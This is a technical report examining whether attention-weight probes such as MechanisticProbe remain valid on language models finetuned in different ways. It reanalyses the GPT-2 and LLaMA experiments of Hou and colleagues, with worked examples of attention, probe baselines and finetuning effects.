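# Whether attention probes remain valid for finetuned language models, and how to argue that a result holds across finetuning settings

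## What do attention probes read, and what does it mean for one to remain valid?

An attention probe is a simple classifier, or sometimes just a score, that researchers apply to a language model's attention weights to guess how the model solves a task. Attention weights are numbers that set how much each piece of a text draws on the pieces before it. They are easy to extract and plot, and if the largest ones fall on the relevant parts of a question, that is at least a hint that the model works from those parts.

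Researchers usually build such a probe on one or two versions of a model. Most versions that people use have been finetuned, meaning trained further from a pretrained base model, in one of many ways. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, finetuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in four ways and ran a probe called MechanisticProbe on each result. They took the similar scores as support for using the probe on partially finetuned models in general. Whether that generalization is sound depends on what an attention weight can reveal and on what "valid" means.

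### From text to attention weights

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or groups of digits. For example, the tokenizer of a model that Anthropic researchers examined in a 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread article splits 1776 into 1 and 776. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2), and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

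Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vectors between the layers the residual stream: a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $h$ is the stream as it enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

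The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a model that has to compare two numbers in a list must use attention at some layer to bring them together.

An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel and add up their outputs. Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which settle where information comes from, and a value matrix and an output matrix, which settle what moves. At position $t$ the head computes a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$, and at every position $s$ up to and including $t$ a key $k_s = W_K h_s$. It then scores each position by the dot product of query and key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

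$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'} / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. These weights, for one head at one position, are its attention pattern there.

Take the input "3 8 5" and a head at the last position, with invented scores:

| Token | Score | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
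| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The head puts most of its weight on the 3, but its output also depends on the value vectors. The value matrix turns the stream at each position into a value vector, the head averages those vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix writes the result back into the stream. With weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would average to (0.91, 0.33), mostly from the 3. Suppose finetuning changes only this head's value matrix, and the values become (0, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0). The average is then (0, 0.45), all of it from the 8. The weights are the same as before, so a probe that reads only the weights cannot detect the change.

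Elhage and colleagues point out that which tokens a head moves information from is algebraically separable from what information it moves, but the two can still be coupled in a trained model. A 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread found evidence that they are, though it describes why models attend where they do as the core open problem. An attention pattern is therefore better evidence of what a head moves if someone has checked the coupling in that model.

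Describing a head by a single function is also risky, because the description may fit the head on one kind of text and miss what it does on another. The 2026 article on heads describes an early-layer head that counts characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, the researchers identified three distinct behaviours in the head's attention patterns. One is attending from "776" back to "1" when the year 1776 is split into those two tokens.

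### Probes, and two tools with the same name

A probe is a small model fitted to predict some property from the internals of a larger model, whose weights stay fixed. Most published probes are activation probes, which take internal vectors as input, such as those in the residual stream. In the simplest case, an activation probe takes a vector $h$ and computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, with $W$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. An attention probe takes attention patterns as input instead.

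Some attention probes need no fitting. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) scores each head by the share of its attention that goes to certain target positions, such as the previous token, divided by the share they would get if attention were spread evenly. With one target in a context of 101 tokens, the even share is 1/100, so a head that puts half its attention on the target scores 50. A head must score above 30 to get a label. The score also depends on context length, so putting half the attention on the target in a context of 21 tokens scores only 10.

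GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and for a text of 100 tokens each head produces a 100 by 100 grid of attention weights, which comes to 1.44 million entries in total. Because raw attention is so large, probes mostly use a summary of it, such as the pattern at the last position or an average over heads. The choice of summary determines which changes in attention the probe can detect.

The name "attention probe" has a second meaning, now probably the more common one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use it for a classifier of activations that learns its own query vector, weights the token positions with it, and classifies the weighted result. Google DeepMind built such classifiers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. EleutherAI's *attention probes* and the ones in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language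 Models* (2026) also work this way. These probes compute their own attention weights and don't use the model's attention patterns. They are activation probes, so this report doesn't count them as attention probes.

### Why probes are simple, and what their scores need beside them

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself and score well on almost any input that preserves the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the size of this effect in activation probes. They fitted probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and fitted the probes again. Grammatical information doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can only memorise them.

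A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Later work gives more reason to worry about probe capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a complex enough mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to an arbitrary account of its computation.

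Random tags are one way to get a control baseline, the score that the same probe reaches where there is nothing to find. Another is to run the probe on a model with random weights. That baseline can be surprisingly high. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), activation probes on a fully re-initialised model kept about 40% of the accuracy they had on the trained one, because even an untrained network passes along information about its input. Hou and colleagues build the correction into the score. With raw score $s$ and random-model baseline $b$, they report

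$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b},$$

so that a raw 0.80 against a baseline of 0.50 becomes 0.60.

Of the two baselines, only the control task can show that one finetuned model has become easier to probe than another for some irrelevant reason, because it is run on each model separately. A randomly initialised GPT-2 gives the same score whichever finetuned GPT-2 it is compared with, so subtracting that score removes only what a probe can get from the architecture and the input. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem when comparing two layers of ELMo. Raw accuracy was slightly higher for the first layer (97.2 to 96.6), while selectivity was higher for the second (31.4 to 26.0). They suggest that the first layer may simply make the identity of the word easier to read off. A comparison between a base model and a finetuned one can go wrong in the same way.

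Control tasks can also be misleading about selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence indicates that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help with learning random labels. A vector that preserves the word's identity makes any mapping from words to tags easier to learn, even a random one.

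The control also has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses activation probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore also shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat that control in all 50 cases. Attention probes are at least as exposed to this shortcut, because an attention pattern at position n has n entries in any model, trained or not.

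### Information that is there but does nothing

Even when the probe is simple and the baseline is low, a high score shows only that the information is decodable, not that the model uses it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, from a course on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy. The count is more likely a by-product of things the model needs than something it uses to predict text.

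To find out whether the model uses something, researchers run a causal test: they remove or replace an internal component and measure what happens to the output. For a linear activation probe with direction $w$, one version subtracts from each vector its component along $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and checks whether the model gets worse at the task. Another transplants that component from one input into the run on a different input and checks whether the answer follows. A clear effect is good evidence of use. The absence of an effect is weaker evidence against it since, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold the same information in several places.

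The obvious causal test for attention is to switch off a head. This removes the head's values along with its attention pattern, so a drop in accuracy shows that the head matters but not whether the pattern does. A more specific test replaces the row of attention weights with uniform weights or with the row from another input, and leaves the values unchanged. Barez and colleagues urge particular caution about probes on attention patterns because researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's outputs.

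### The kinds of finetuning

Finetuning methods differ in which parameters they update. Full finetuning updates all of them. Attention-only finetuning updates the query, key, value and output matrices and freezes the rest. MLP-only finetuning updates the MLP weights, but it can still change attention patterns in every layer after the first because it changes the residual stream from which those layers compute queries and keys. Bias-only finetuning updates the constant vectors that the model adds after its matrix multiplications. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$, giving $W + BA$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

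The training objective is a separate choice. Supervised finetuning raises the probability of given target outputs. Preference-based finetuning uses pairs of answers in which one has been judged better, and makes that answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Preference-based finetuning and reinforcement learning overlap, since developers often train the reward function on preferences.

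Any of these objectives can be used with any choice of parameters to update. A finetuning setting is a combination of base model, updated parameters, objective, data and training length, so four settings that differ only in the updated parameters cover few of the possible combinations.

### Three questions in one

"The probe remains valid" can mean that a frozen probe, fitted on one model and applied unchanged to another, still predicts correctly. It can mean that a refitted probe, fitted again on the finetuned model with the same procedure, still gives meaningful scores. Or it can mean that the researchers' mechanism claim still holds. This claim describes how the model computes its answer and is based on the probe and their other tests.

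A frozen probe can fail where a refitted one works, even when the model's behaviour has not changed. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream rotates the stream without changing the model's behaviour. A frozen activation probe would then read the wrong direction and generally fail, and refitting would repair it. A frozen attention probe would give the same output as before, because the rotation leaves every query and key, and so every attention weight, unchanged. However, swapping two heads in a layer also leaves behaviour unchanged, because the layer adds their outputs. If head 5 were swapped with another, a frozen attention probe that relies on head 5 would read the wrong head, while a probe that averages over heads would be unaffected. Real finetuning does not make exact rotations or swaps, though Barez and colleagues report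 that the directions of some features can rotate during it. Still, a frozen activation probe's success or failure on a finetuned model is poor evidence of whether a frozen attention probe would work there.

The mechanism claim can fail while both kinds of probe do well. Imagine a base model that picks the smallest number in a list. Its head 5 attends to the smallest number and copies it to the last position, where later layers turn it into the answer. The probe names whichever number gets the most weight from head 5, and refitting means choosing the best head again. Here are three invented finetuned versions of that model:

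| What finetuning did | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | "The model answers by copying the smallest number through attention" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 5 and 9 traded places | Fails | Works | True |
| Head 5 attends as before, but later layers ignore it and the model repeats the first number in the list | Works | Works | False |
| Heads 5 and 9 traded places, and later layers ignore both and the model repeats the first number | Fails | Works | False |

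If the finetuning data always put the smallest number first, the model in the middle row answers correctly on similar lists, and its probe scores are as good as the base model's. Overwriting head 5's attention row would not change the model's answer, which would show that the answer does not depend on that row.

The refitted probe works in all three rows, but this shows only part of what validity in the refitted sense requires. The probe must score high where the attention pattern carries the information and at its control baseline where the pattern does not. If finetuning had wiped out the pattern altogether, for example, a baseline score would be correct. The baseline requirement can be tested only on a finetuned model whose attention is known to lack the information.

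## What happened when one attention probe was run on four kinds of finetuned model?

Hou and colleagues compared finetuning methods as a side check in a larger study, published in December 2023 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. They wanted to know whether language models answer multi-step questions by recalling answers from pretraining or by going through the steps. They hypothesized that a model that goes through the steps has a matching structure in its attention, and they built MechanisticProbe to look for it.

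### The task and its reasoning tree

The main task was to find the k-th smallest number in a list of 16. Hou and colleagues generated the lists at random, using only numbers that GPT-2 encodes as a single token. For each k from 1 to 8, they finetuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on about 980,000 lists for two epochs, and generated 10,000 more for validation and testing. There are so many possible lists that the test lists were very unlikely to appear in the training data.

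A reasoning tree shows which inputs a solution needs and in what order. For example, finding the third smallest number (k = 3) in the list "9 4 7 2" requires the three smallest numbers, 2, 4 and 7. The 2 and the 4 are leaves, at height 0, and the 7 is the root, at height 1, because it is the answer. The 9 is not in the tree. A model that follows this tree first picks out the k smallest numbers and then picks the largest of them.

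The tree is the researchers' assumption about how the model solves the task. Another procedure would be to count, for each number, how many others in the list are smaller, and output the number whose count is k − 1. MechanisticProbe measures how well attention fits the assumed tree and does not test for other procedures.

### From 36,864 weights to 192

For a 16-token input, GPT-2's 144 heads produce 36,864 attention weights, though nearly half are zero because no position attends to later ones. Hou and colleagues wanted a simple probe, so they reduced the number of weights in two steps.

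They first keep only the attention patterns at the last position, since the model predicts the next token from there. That leaves 2,304 weights. They then average over the 12 heads in each layer, which leaves 192 weights, or 12 for each number in the list (one per layer). The probe's only information about the model is these averages, which measure how much attention the last position gives each number in each layer.

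To check that the last position is enough, they built lists for k = 2 with the two useful numbers always at positions 8 and 12. Plots of the full attention grid looked much like those for the last position alone, with most positions attending to both numbers in the lower layers and to the answer in the upper layers. They compared the plots by eye and did not compute a score.

Averaging over heads loses more information. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its weight on the smallest number and 0.1 on the second smallest, while another head does the opposite. Their average is 0.5 on each number, the same as for two heads that each split their weight evenly between the two. Hou and colleagues list this among their limitations and note that heads can have different functions.

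They also explain why they keep the layers separate. Some earlier methods chain the layers together to estimate how much of each token's information has reached the end. In a model that can only attend backwards, every position can draw on the first token, so the first token's share grows with every layer. If each position gives it at least a share $\epsilon$ of its attention in each of $L$ layers, its accumulated share is at least

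$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^L.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first token's share of the accumulated weight is 72% after 12 layers and 97% after 32. A probe on the accumulated weights would therefore mostly measure attention to the first token, whatever the task.

### Two classifiers and two scores

Predicting a whole tree at once is hard, so Hou and colleagues split the problem between two classifiers. A usefulness classifier predicts whether a number is in the tree. A height classifier then predicts whether each number that is actually in the tree is a leaf or the root. In this task, the two predictions determine the whole tree because only one number sits above the leaves.

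Both are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the most common label among the labelled cases with the most similar attention weights. They have no weights of their own to train, which limits how much of the task they can learn by themselves. Hou and colleagues do not report how many neighbours they used, or which examples they used for lookup and which for testing. They also do not describe using a classifier built on one model to label the attention of another, so their comparisons between models are best read as comparisons of probes refitted to each model.

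Each classifier's score is its macro F1. The F1 of a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of cases given the label that are correct) and recall (the fraction of cases that should have the label that were given it). Macro F1 is the average over labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For k = 2, only 2 of the 16 numbers are useful, so a classifier that calls every number useless is right 87.5% of the time. Its F1 is 93.3 for "useless" and 0 for "useful", which gives a macro F1 of only 46.7.

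Correcting both values for the control baseline, a randomly initialised GPT-2, gives the usefulness score $S_{P1}$ and the height score $S_{P2}$. For k = 2, the usefulness classifier reached 96.77 on the finetuned model and 48.60 on the random one, so

$$S_{P1} = \frac{96.77 - 48.60}{100 - 48.60} = \frac{48.17}{51.40} \approx 0.937,$$

or 93.7 on the percentage scale that Hou and colleagues use.

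The baseline of 48.60 is close to the 46.7 of a classifier that never finds a useful number, so the attention of an untrained GPT-2 carries almost no information about which numbers are small. The height classifier's baseline for k = 2 is much higher, at 73.18, although guessing between two equally common labels would give about 50. This is probably because even random weights make attention depend on which tokens are in the list, and a very low number is more often the smallest than the second smallest. Pretrained GPT-2's raw height F1 of 78.72 falls to 20.65 after correction.

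Hou and colleagues call this baseline a control task and cite Hewitt and Liang for it, although Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomise the labels, not the model.

### GPT-2 before and after finetuning

Pretrained GPT-2 ("Before" in the table) got every list wrong. After finetuning, its accuracy was above 91% for every k, and both scores had risen steeply.

| k | $S_{P1}$ after | $S_{P1}$ before | $S_{P2}$ after | $S_{P2}$ before | Accuracy after (%) |
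|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.94 | 7.09 | – | – | 99.63 |
| 2 | 93.71 | 5.88 | 98.05 | 20.65 | 99.42 |
| 3 | 91.62 | 13.48 | 95.76 | 13.59 | 98.23 |
| 4 | 88.34 | 20.73 | 92.52 | 8.04 | 94.89 |
| 5 | 87.54 | 24.15 | 88.17 | 13.81 | 93.38 |
| 6 | 86.89 | 24.82 | 95.06 | 11.18 | 92.62 |
| 7 | 76.61 | 25.87 | 91.56 | < 1 | 91.37 |
| 8 | 78.73 | 22.30 | 93.93 | 1.06 | 91.29 |

For k = 1, the tree has only one node, so there is no height to predict. Two of the published height scores do not match the raw F1 values in the appendix. The raw values give the pretrained model a score of about 1.4 for k = 5, not the published 13.81, and the finetuned model about 94.9 for k = 7, not 91.56. Neither correction would change the contrast between the two models.

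The pretrained model's usefulness scores are low but not zero, reaching about 25 for the larger values of k. Hou and colleagues noticed that its eleventh layer often gives slightly more attention to the largest number in the list. The model was apparently somewhat sensitive to size before finetuning, even though it could not do the task.

Hou and colleagues then ran the probe on the first layer alone, on the first two, and so on up to all 12. In the finetuned models, $S_{P1}$ was high after the first few layers and rose gradually from there, while $S_{P2}$ did not get high until layer 10. Plots of the average attention weights are consistent with this, with the lower layers attending to the k smallest numbers and the upper layers to the k-th smallest. Hou and colleagues' mechanism claim, which they conclude from these results, is that finetuned GPT-2 solves the task in two steps, following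 the tree.

### The pruning test

High scores could also come from attention patterns the model does not use, so Hou and colleagues added a causal test. For each head, they averaged the attention pattern at the last position over the test lists twice, once with the numbers sorted by size and once in their original order. They then computed the entropy of each average, which is low if the weight falls on a few places and high if it is spread out.

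A head that always attends to the third number in the list has a position entropy of 0. The lists are random, so the third number can have any rank, and the head's size entropy is close to the maximum of 4 bits for 16 numbers. The reverse is true of a head that always attends to the smallest number. Most heads in the finetuned model had one entropy clearly lower than the other.

Hou and colleagues removed attention heads gradually, starting with those with the lowest entropy. Removing the 10% with the lowest size entropy, about 14 of the 144 heads, sharply reduced accuracy, but removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy made little difference. For k = 1, the model still did well after they removed 90% of its heads, as long as they removed the position-sensitive ones first.

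This is fairly good evidence that finetuned GPT-2 needs its size-sensitive heads, but its link to MechanisticProbe is looser than the paper's introduction suggests. The entropy measure picked out the pruned heads. The introduction describes them as heads that the probe had identified, but the probe averages over heads and so cannot identify any. Hou and colleagues argue that removing size-sensitive heads would change the probe's scores, since the tree depends on size and not on position, but they don't report scores from the pruned models. Their conference poster describes the test as corrupting the reasoning trees in attention, but because the test removes whole heads, the accuracy drop cannot be attributed to the attention pattern alone.

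### Four ways to finetune the same model

The results so far come from GPT-2 finetuned by updating all its parameters. To test whether the results depend on that, Hou and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 in three more ways, updating only the attention parameters, only the MLP parameters or only the biases. They set k = 2 and used lists of 16 numbers as before, then ran the probe on all four finetuned models and the pretrained one.

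| Parameters updated | Test accuracy (%) | Probe scores, compared with full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.42 | – |
| Attention only | 99.31 | Roughly the same |
| MLP only | 94.11 | Roughly the same |
| Biases only | 76.84 | Different |

The appendix shows the scores in a bar chart, without exact values. The fully finetuned model is presumably the k = 2 model from the main results, since their accuracy is the same, and that model's scores are 93.71 and 98.05. No exact scores are available for the other three models, so "roughly the same" could mean a difference of one point or several.

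Hou and colleagues also plotted each model's average attention at the last position. They describe the attention-only and MLP-only plots as quite similar to the full finetuning plot, and the bias-only plot as slightly different. MLP-only finetuning can produce a similar plot because changes to the MLPs can alter attention through the residual stream.

Hou and colleagues speculate that the bias-only model's scores differ because it did not learn the task well. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They finetuned GPT-2 on lists of 64 numbers, with k going up to 32, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 15% as k grew. The usefulness score stayed above 30 throughout, while the height score dropped to 0 at around k = 20. So a model that does the task badly can have much lower scores, though the two scores need not fall together.

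Why the bias-only model did so much worse is a separate question. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) found that training only the biases works surprisingly well on BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. Biases make up about 0.09% of the parameters in the smaller version of BERT. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, training only the biases averaged 82.4, compared with 82.3 for full finetuning.

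On a question-answering dataset, Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that bias-only training beat full finetuning when there were few examples, but did worse when there were many. On the largest GLUE task, with 393,000 training examples, the smaller BERT scored 81.4 with bias-only training and 83.5 with full finetuning. Hou and colleagues trained on more than twice as many examples, so we would expect some shortfall, but theirs was more than 22 points.

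The task may account for part of the rest. Ben-Zaken and colleagues take their results as evidence that finetuning mainly brings out knowledge from pretraining. Pretrained GPT-2 gets no lists right, so it may have had less relevant knowledge to bring out. The bias-only model may also have been undertrained. Hou and colleagues describe their finetuning settings as roughly identical for all GPT-2 models and give a single learning rate, 0.000001, which may be too low when so few parameters are trained.

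The paper doesn't include two models that would have tested its explanation: a bias-only model trained until its accuracy matched that of the others, and a fully finetuned model stopped at about 77% accuracy. If low accuracy is the cause, the first should have scores similar to the original fully finetuned model's, and the second should have scores similar to the original bias-only model's.

### Three versions of the conclusion

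Hou and colleagues state the result more generally in some parts of their paper than in others. In a footnote to the main text, they write that different finetuning methods "would not influence probing results", without mentioning the bias-only model or the restriction to k = 2.

The appendix has two more versions of this claim. After comparing the full, attention-only and MLP-only models, Hou and colleagues write that the consistent results "ensure the general usage" of the probe on current large language models with partial finetuning. But after discussing the bias-only model, they write that the results "can support" general use, provided there are no significant drops in performance.

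The last version is the most careful. Its condition means that someone who wants to use the probe on a new finetuned model would first have to check that the model does the task well. But its wording still covers "different finetuning settings" in general, while the experiment varied only which parameters were updated.

### LLaMA with four examples and with finetuning

Hou and colleagues also probed a larger model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on questions in ordinary language. Most of these came from ProofWriter, a dataset of small theorem-proving problems. Each problem gives facts and rules, and the task is to decide whether a statement is true. For instance, "Erin is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough" together imply that Erin is rough. The fact is the leaf of the tree and the rule is the root.

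They kept only problems with trees of depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the dataset. The probe needs a single correct tree to compare with, and longer problems often have more than one valid tree because a model could combine two rules before applying them to the fact.

A ProofWriter statement has several tokens, so the probe needs one more summary. For each token of the question, it averages the attention weights to the tokens of a statement, and then it takes the largest of these averages:

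$$A^{\text{cross}}[i] = \max_{t_j \in Q}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{t_s \in S_i} A[s, j],$$

where $Q$ is the question, $S_i$ is a statement and $A[s, j]$ is the weight between the two tokens. If one question token gives the two tokens of a statement weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.1, the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, and the statement gets 0.3.

Hou and colleagues compared two versions of LLaMA. The first was the pretrained model with four solved examples in its prompt (4-shot). They chose four because it worked best. Accuracy on depth-0 problems was 50% with no examples, 76% with two, 82% with four and 54% with eight. The second version was finetuned on ProofWriter with only the attention parameters updated, and it got every problem right.

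| Depth | Statements | 4-shot accuracy (%) | $S_{P1}$, 4-shot | $S_{P1}$, finetuned | $S_{P2}$, 4-shot | $S_{P2}$, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 81.72 | 57.21 | 49.08 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 48.14 | 93.34 | 96.22 |
| 1 | 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 40.09 | 83.75 | 96.44 |
| 1 | 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 32.70 | 77.58 | 93.45 |
| 1 | 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 21.07 | 77.85 | 89.31 |
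| 1 | 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 15.84 | 79.99 | 94.11 |
| 1 | 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 17.33 | 80.32 | 94.42 |

The finetuned model has the higher scores in every row at depth 1. At depth 0, its accuracy is 18 points higher, but its usefulness score is about 8 points lower. Hou and colleagues nonetheless write that the finetuned model always has the higher scores, and infer that finetuning made LLaMA follow the tree more clearly.

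The usefulness scores are much lower than GPT-2's, and they fall as irrelevant statements are added. With 24 statements, the finetuned model still answers every problem correctly, but its $S_{P1}$ is only 17. Either the model finds the relevant statements in a way that this summary of attention mostly doesn't capture, or it needs less information from them than the tree implies.

The probe also used different layers for the two versions of LLaMA. To shrink the input, Hou and colleagues left out the attention from layers that the model could do without, working from the top down and stopping before accuracy had fallen by 5%. This removed the top 13 of 32 layers for the 4-shot model, leaving 19, and the top 16 plus two in the middle for the finetuned model, leaving 14. The appendix gives only one random-model baseline for both, although probes on 19 and 14 layers may have different baselines.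 Part of the difference in scores could therefore come from the choice of layers.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the scores correlate with the 4-shot model's performance. Across 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems, accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with $S_{P2}$ and 0.27 with $S_{P1}$. When they negated one irrelevant statement in each problem, accuracy fell by around 10% where $S_{P2}$ was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high. Accuracy and $S_{P2}$ are both lower on problems with many statements, so some of the correlation may reflect how many long problems a sample contained. They did not repeat these tests on the finetuned model, which makes no errors, so its accuracy could not correlate with the scores.

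The dataset for the second language task, about 1,000 school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, was too small for finetuning. With four examples in the prompt, LLaMA had a near-perfect usefulness score ($S_{P1}$) of 97.49 and an $S_{P2}$ of 61.73, but it answered only 56% of the depth-1 questions correctly.

Later surveys have discussed the mechanism claim more than the finetuning comparison. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the finding that models often reason layer by layer, with lower layers selecting statements and higher layers carrying out the steps. It describes the trees as coming from "transformer activations", although MechanisticProbe reads only attention patterns. It also reports that Guo and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained models guess by surface plausibility when the context contains distractors, and that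 finetuning can make them look up the intermediate facts in sequence instead. This fits the idea that finetuning made LLaMA's reasoning more orderly, but it also means that the 4-shot and finetuned models may have solved the problems in different ways.

Another survey, *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), contrasts the study with work by Dutta and colleagues, who found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 used several reasoning pathways at the same time instead of one. The two findings do not directly conflict, because Dutta and colleagues had the model write out its steps, while Hou and colleagues looked at one-token answers. A probe that averages over attention heads would also have trouble telling parallel pathways apart.

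### What stayed the same

The four-way check used one base model, one task, one value of k and one list length. Hou and colleagues also finetuned a smaller and a larger GPT-2 for another experiment, but they report only the accuracy of those models. They reran their experiments with other random seeds and describe the results as roughly the same, but they don't give the spread.

All four models learned from the correct answers by supervised finetuning, so the check does not cover preference-based finetuning or reinforcement learning. It also does not cover LoRA or other methods that add parameters, because the three partial methods all updated parameters that GPT-2 already had. The LLaMA comparison adds a second base model and a second task, but its only finetuned model used attention-only finetuning.

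The paper reports no pruning test for the attention-only, MLP-only or bias-only GPT-2. For these three models, the evidence is test accuracy, probe scores and plots of average attention.

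## How does finetuning change attention patterns?

Finetuning can change a head's attention pattern without updating the head's parameters, because the pattern also depends on the vectors the head reads. This happened when Hou and colleagues finetuned only the MLPs in GPT-2.

### The three parts of a changed score

Leaving biases aside for now, the score that a head at position $t$ gives to position $s$ before the softmax is

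$$z_{t,s} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{h_t^\top M h_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

where $h_t$ and $h_s$ are the vectors that the head reads at the two positions. If finetuning changes all of these a little, the score changes by approximately

$$\Delta z_{t,s} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(\Delta h_t^\top M h_s + h_t^\top M\, \Delta h_s + h_t^\top \Delta M\, h_s\right).$$

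The first term comes from the changed input at the position that attends, the second from the changed input at the position it attends to, and the third from the changed query and key weights. The approximation leaves out products of two or more changes, which matter when the changes are large.

An attention probe cannot tell these parts from one another. Suppose a head at a position with input (1, 0) chooses between two earlier tokens with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let $M$ be the identity matrix, and ignore the scaling and the position's attention to itself. The scores are 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Each of the following changes raises the second score to 0.5 and leaves the first at 1:

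- The input at the attending position becomes (1, 0.5).
- The input at the second token becomes (0.5, 1).
- The top right entry of $M$ becomes 0.5.

In every case the new weights are 0.622 and 0.378.

The first token lost weight here although its score stayed the same. For small changes, the softmax gives

$$\Delta A_{t,s} \approx A_{t,s}\left(\Delta z_{t,s} - \sum_{s'} A_{t,s'}\, \Delta z_{t,s'}\right),$$

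so a token gains attention only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. The formula also implies that a head with nearly all its weight on one token is hard to shift. Small changes in the scores barely alter weights that are close to 0 or 1.

### What each kind of finetuning can change

The first layer's only inputs are the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and their positions. If finetuning doesn't change the embeddings, the first layer's inputs cannot change. A later layer's inputs can change if finetuning alters the embeddings or any earlier layer.

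| Parameters updated | First-layer attention | Attention in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| All, including embeddings | All three parts | All three parts |
| Query, key, value and output matrices | Query-key weights only | All three parts |
| Value and output matrices | No change | Changed inputs only |
| MLP weights | No change | Changed inputs only |
| Low-rank matrices added to the query or key matrix (LoRA) | Query-key weights, with limited rank | All three parts, of which the query-key part has limited rank |
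| Biases | A shift from the query bias | Changed inputs and a shift from the query bias |

Every row of the table except the first assumes that the normalisation step before each attention module stays the same. In GPT-2 that step has its own bias, so bias-only finetuning can change even the first layer's inputs if it updates that bias.

The MLP row implies that a frozen attention probe that reads only the first layer must give the same output on an MLP-only model as on its base model. MechanisticProbe reads all 12 layers, and 16 of its 192 averaged weights come from the first layer. If the MLP-only GPT-2 scored higher than the pretrained model, the difference must have come from the other 176 weights.

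For LoRA, suppose finetuning replaces $W_Q$ with $W_Q + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ have rank $r$. Then

$$\Delta M = (BA)^\top W_K = A^\top (B^\top W_K),$$

which also has rank at most $r$. With $r = 1$, $A$ is a single row $a^\top$ and $B$ a single column $b$, and the change in a first-layer score is

$$\Delta z_{t,s} = \frac{(a \cdot h_t)\,(b \cdot W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

This is the product of one number computed from the attending token and one computed from the other token. If the first is large for verbs and the second is large for nouns, the update makes verbs attend more to nouns. A higher-rank update can add several such products. Updating both the query and the key matrix raises the maximum rank to $2r$, or 16 for a LoRA of rank 8. Full finetuning of a GPT-2 head, whose queries and keys have length 64, can change $M$ by a matrix of rank up to 128.

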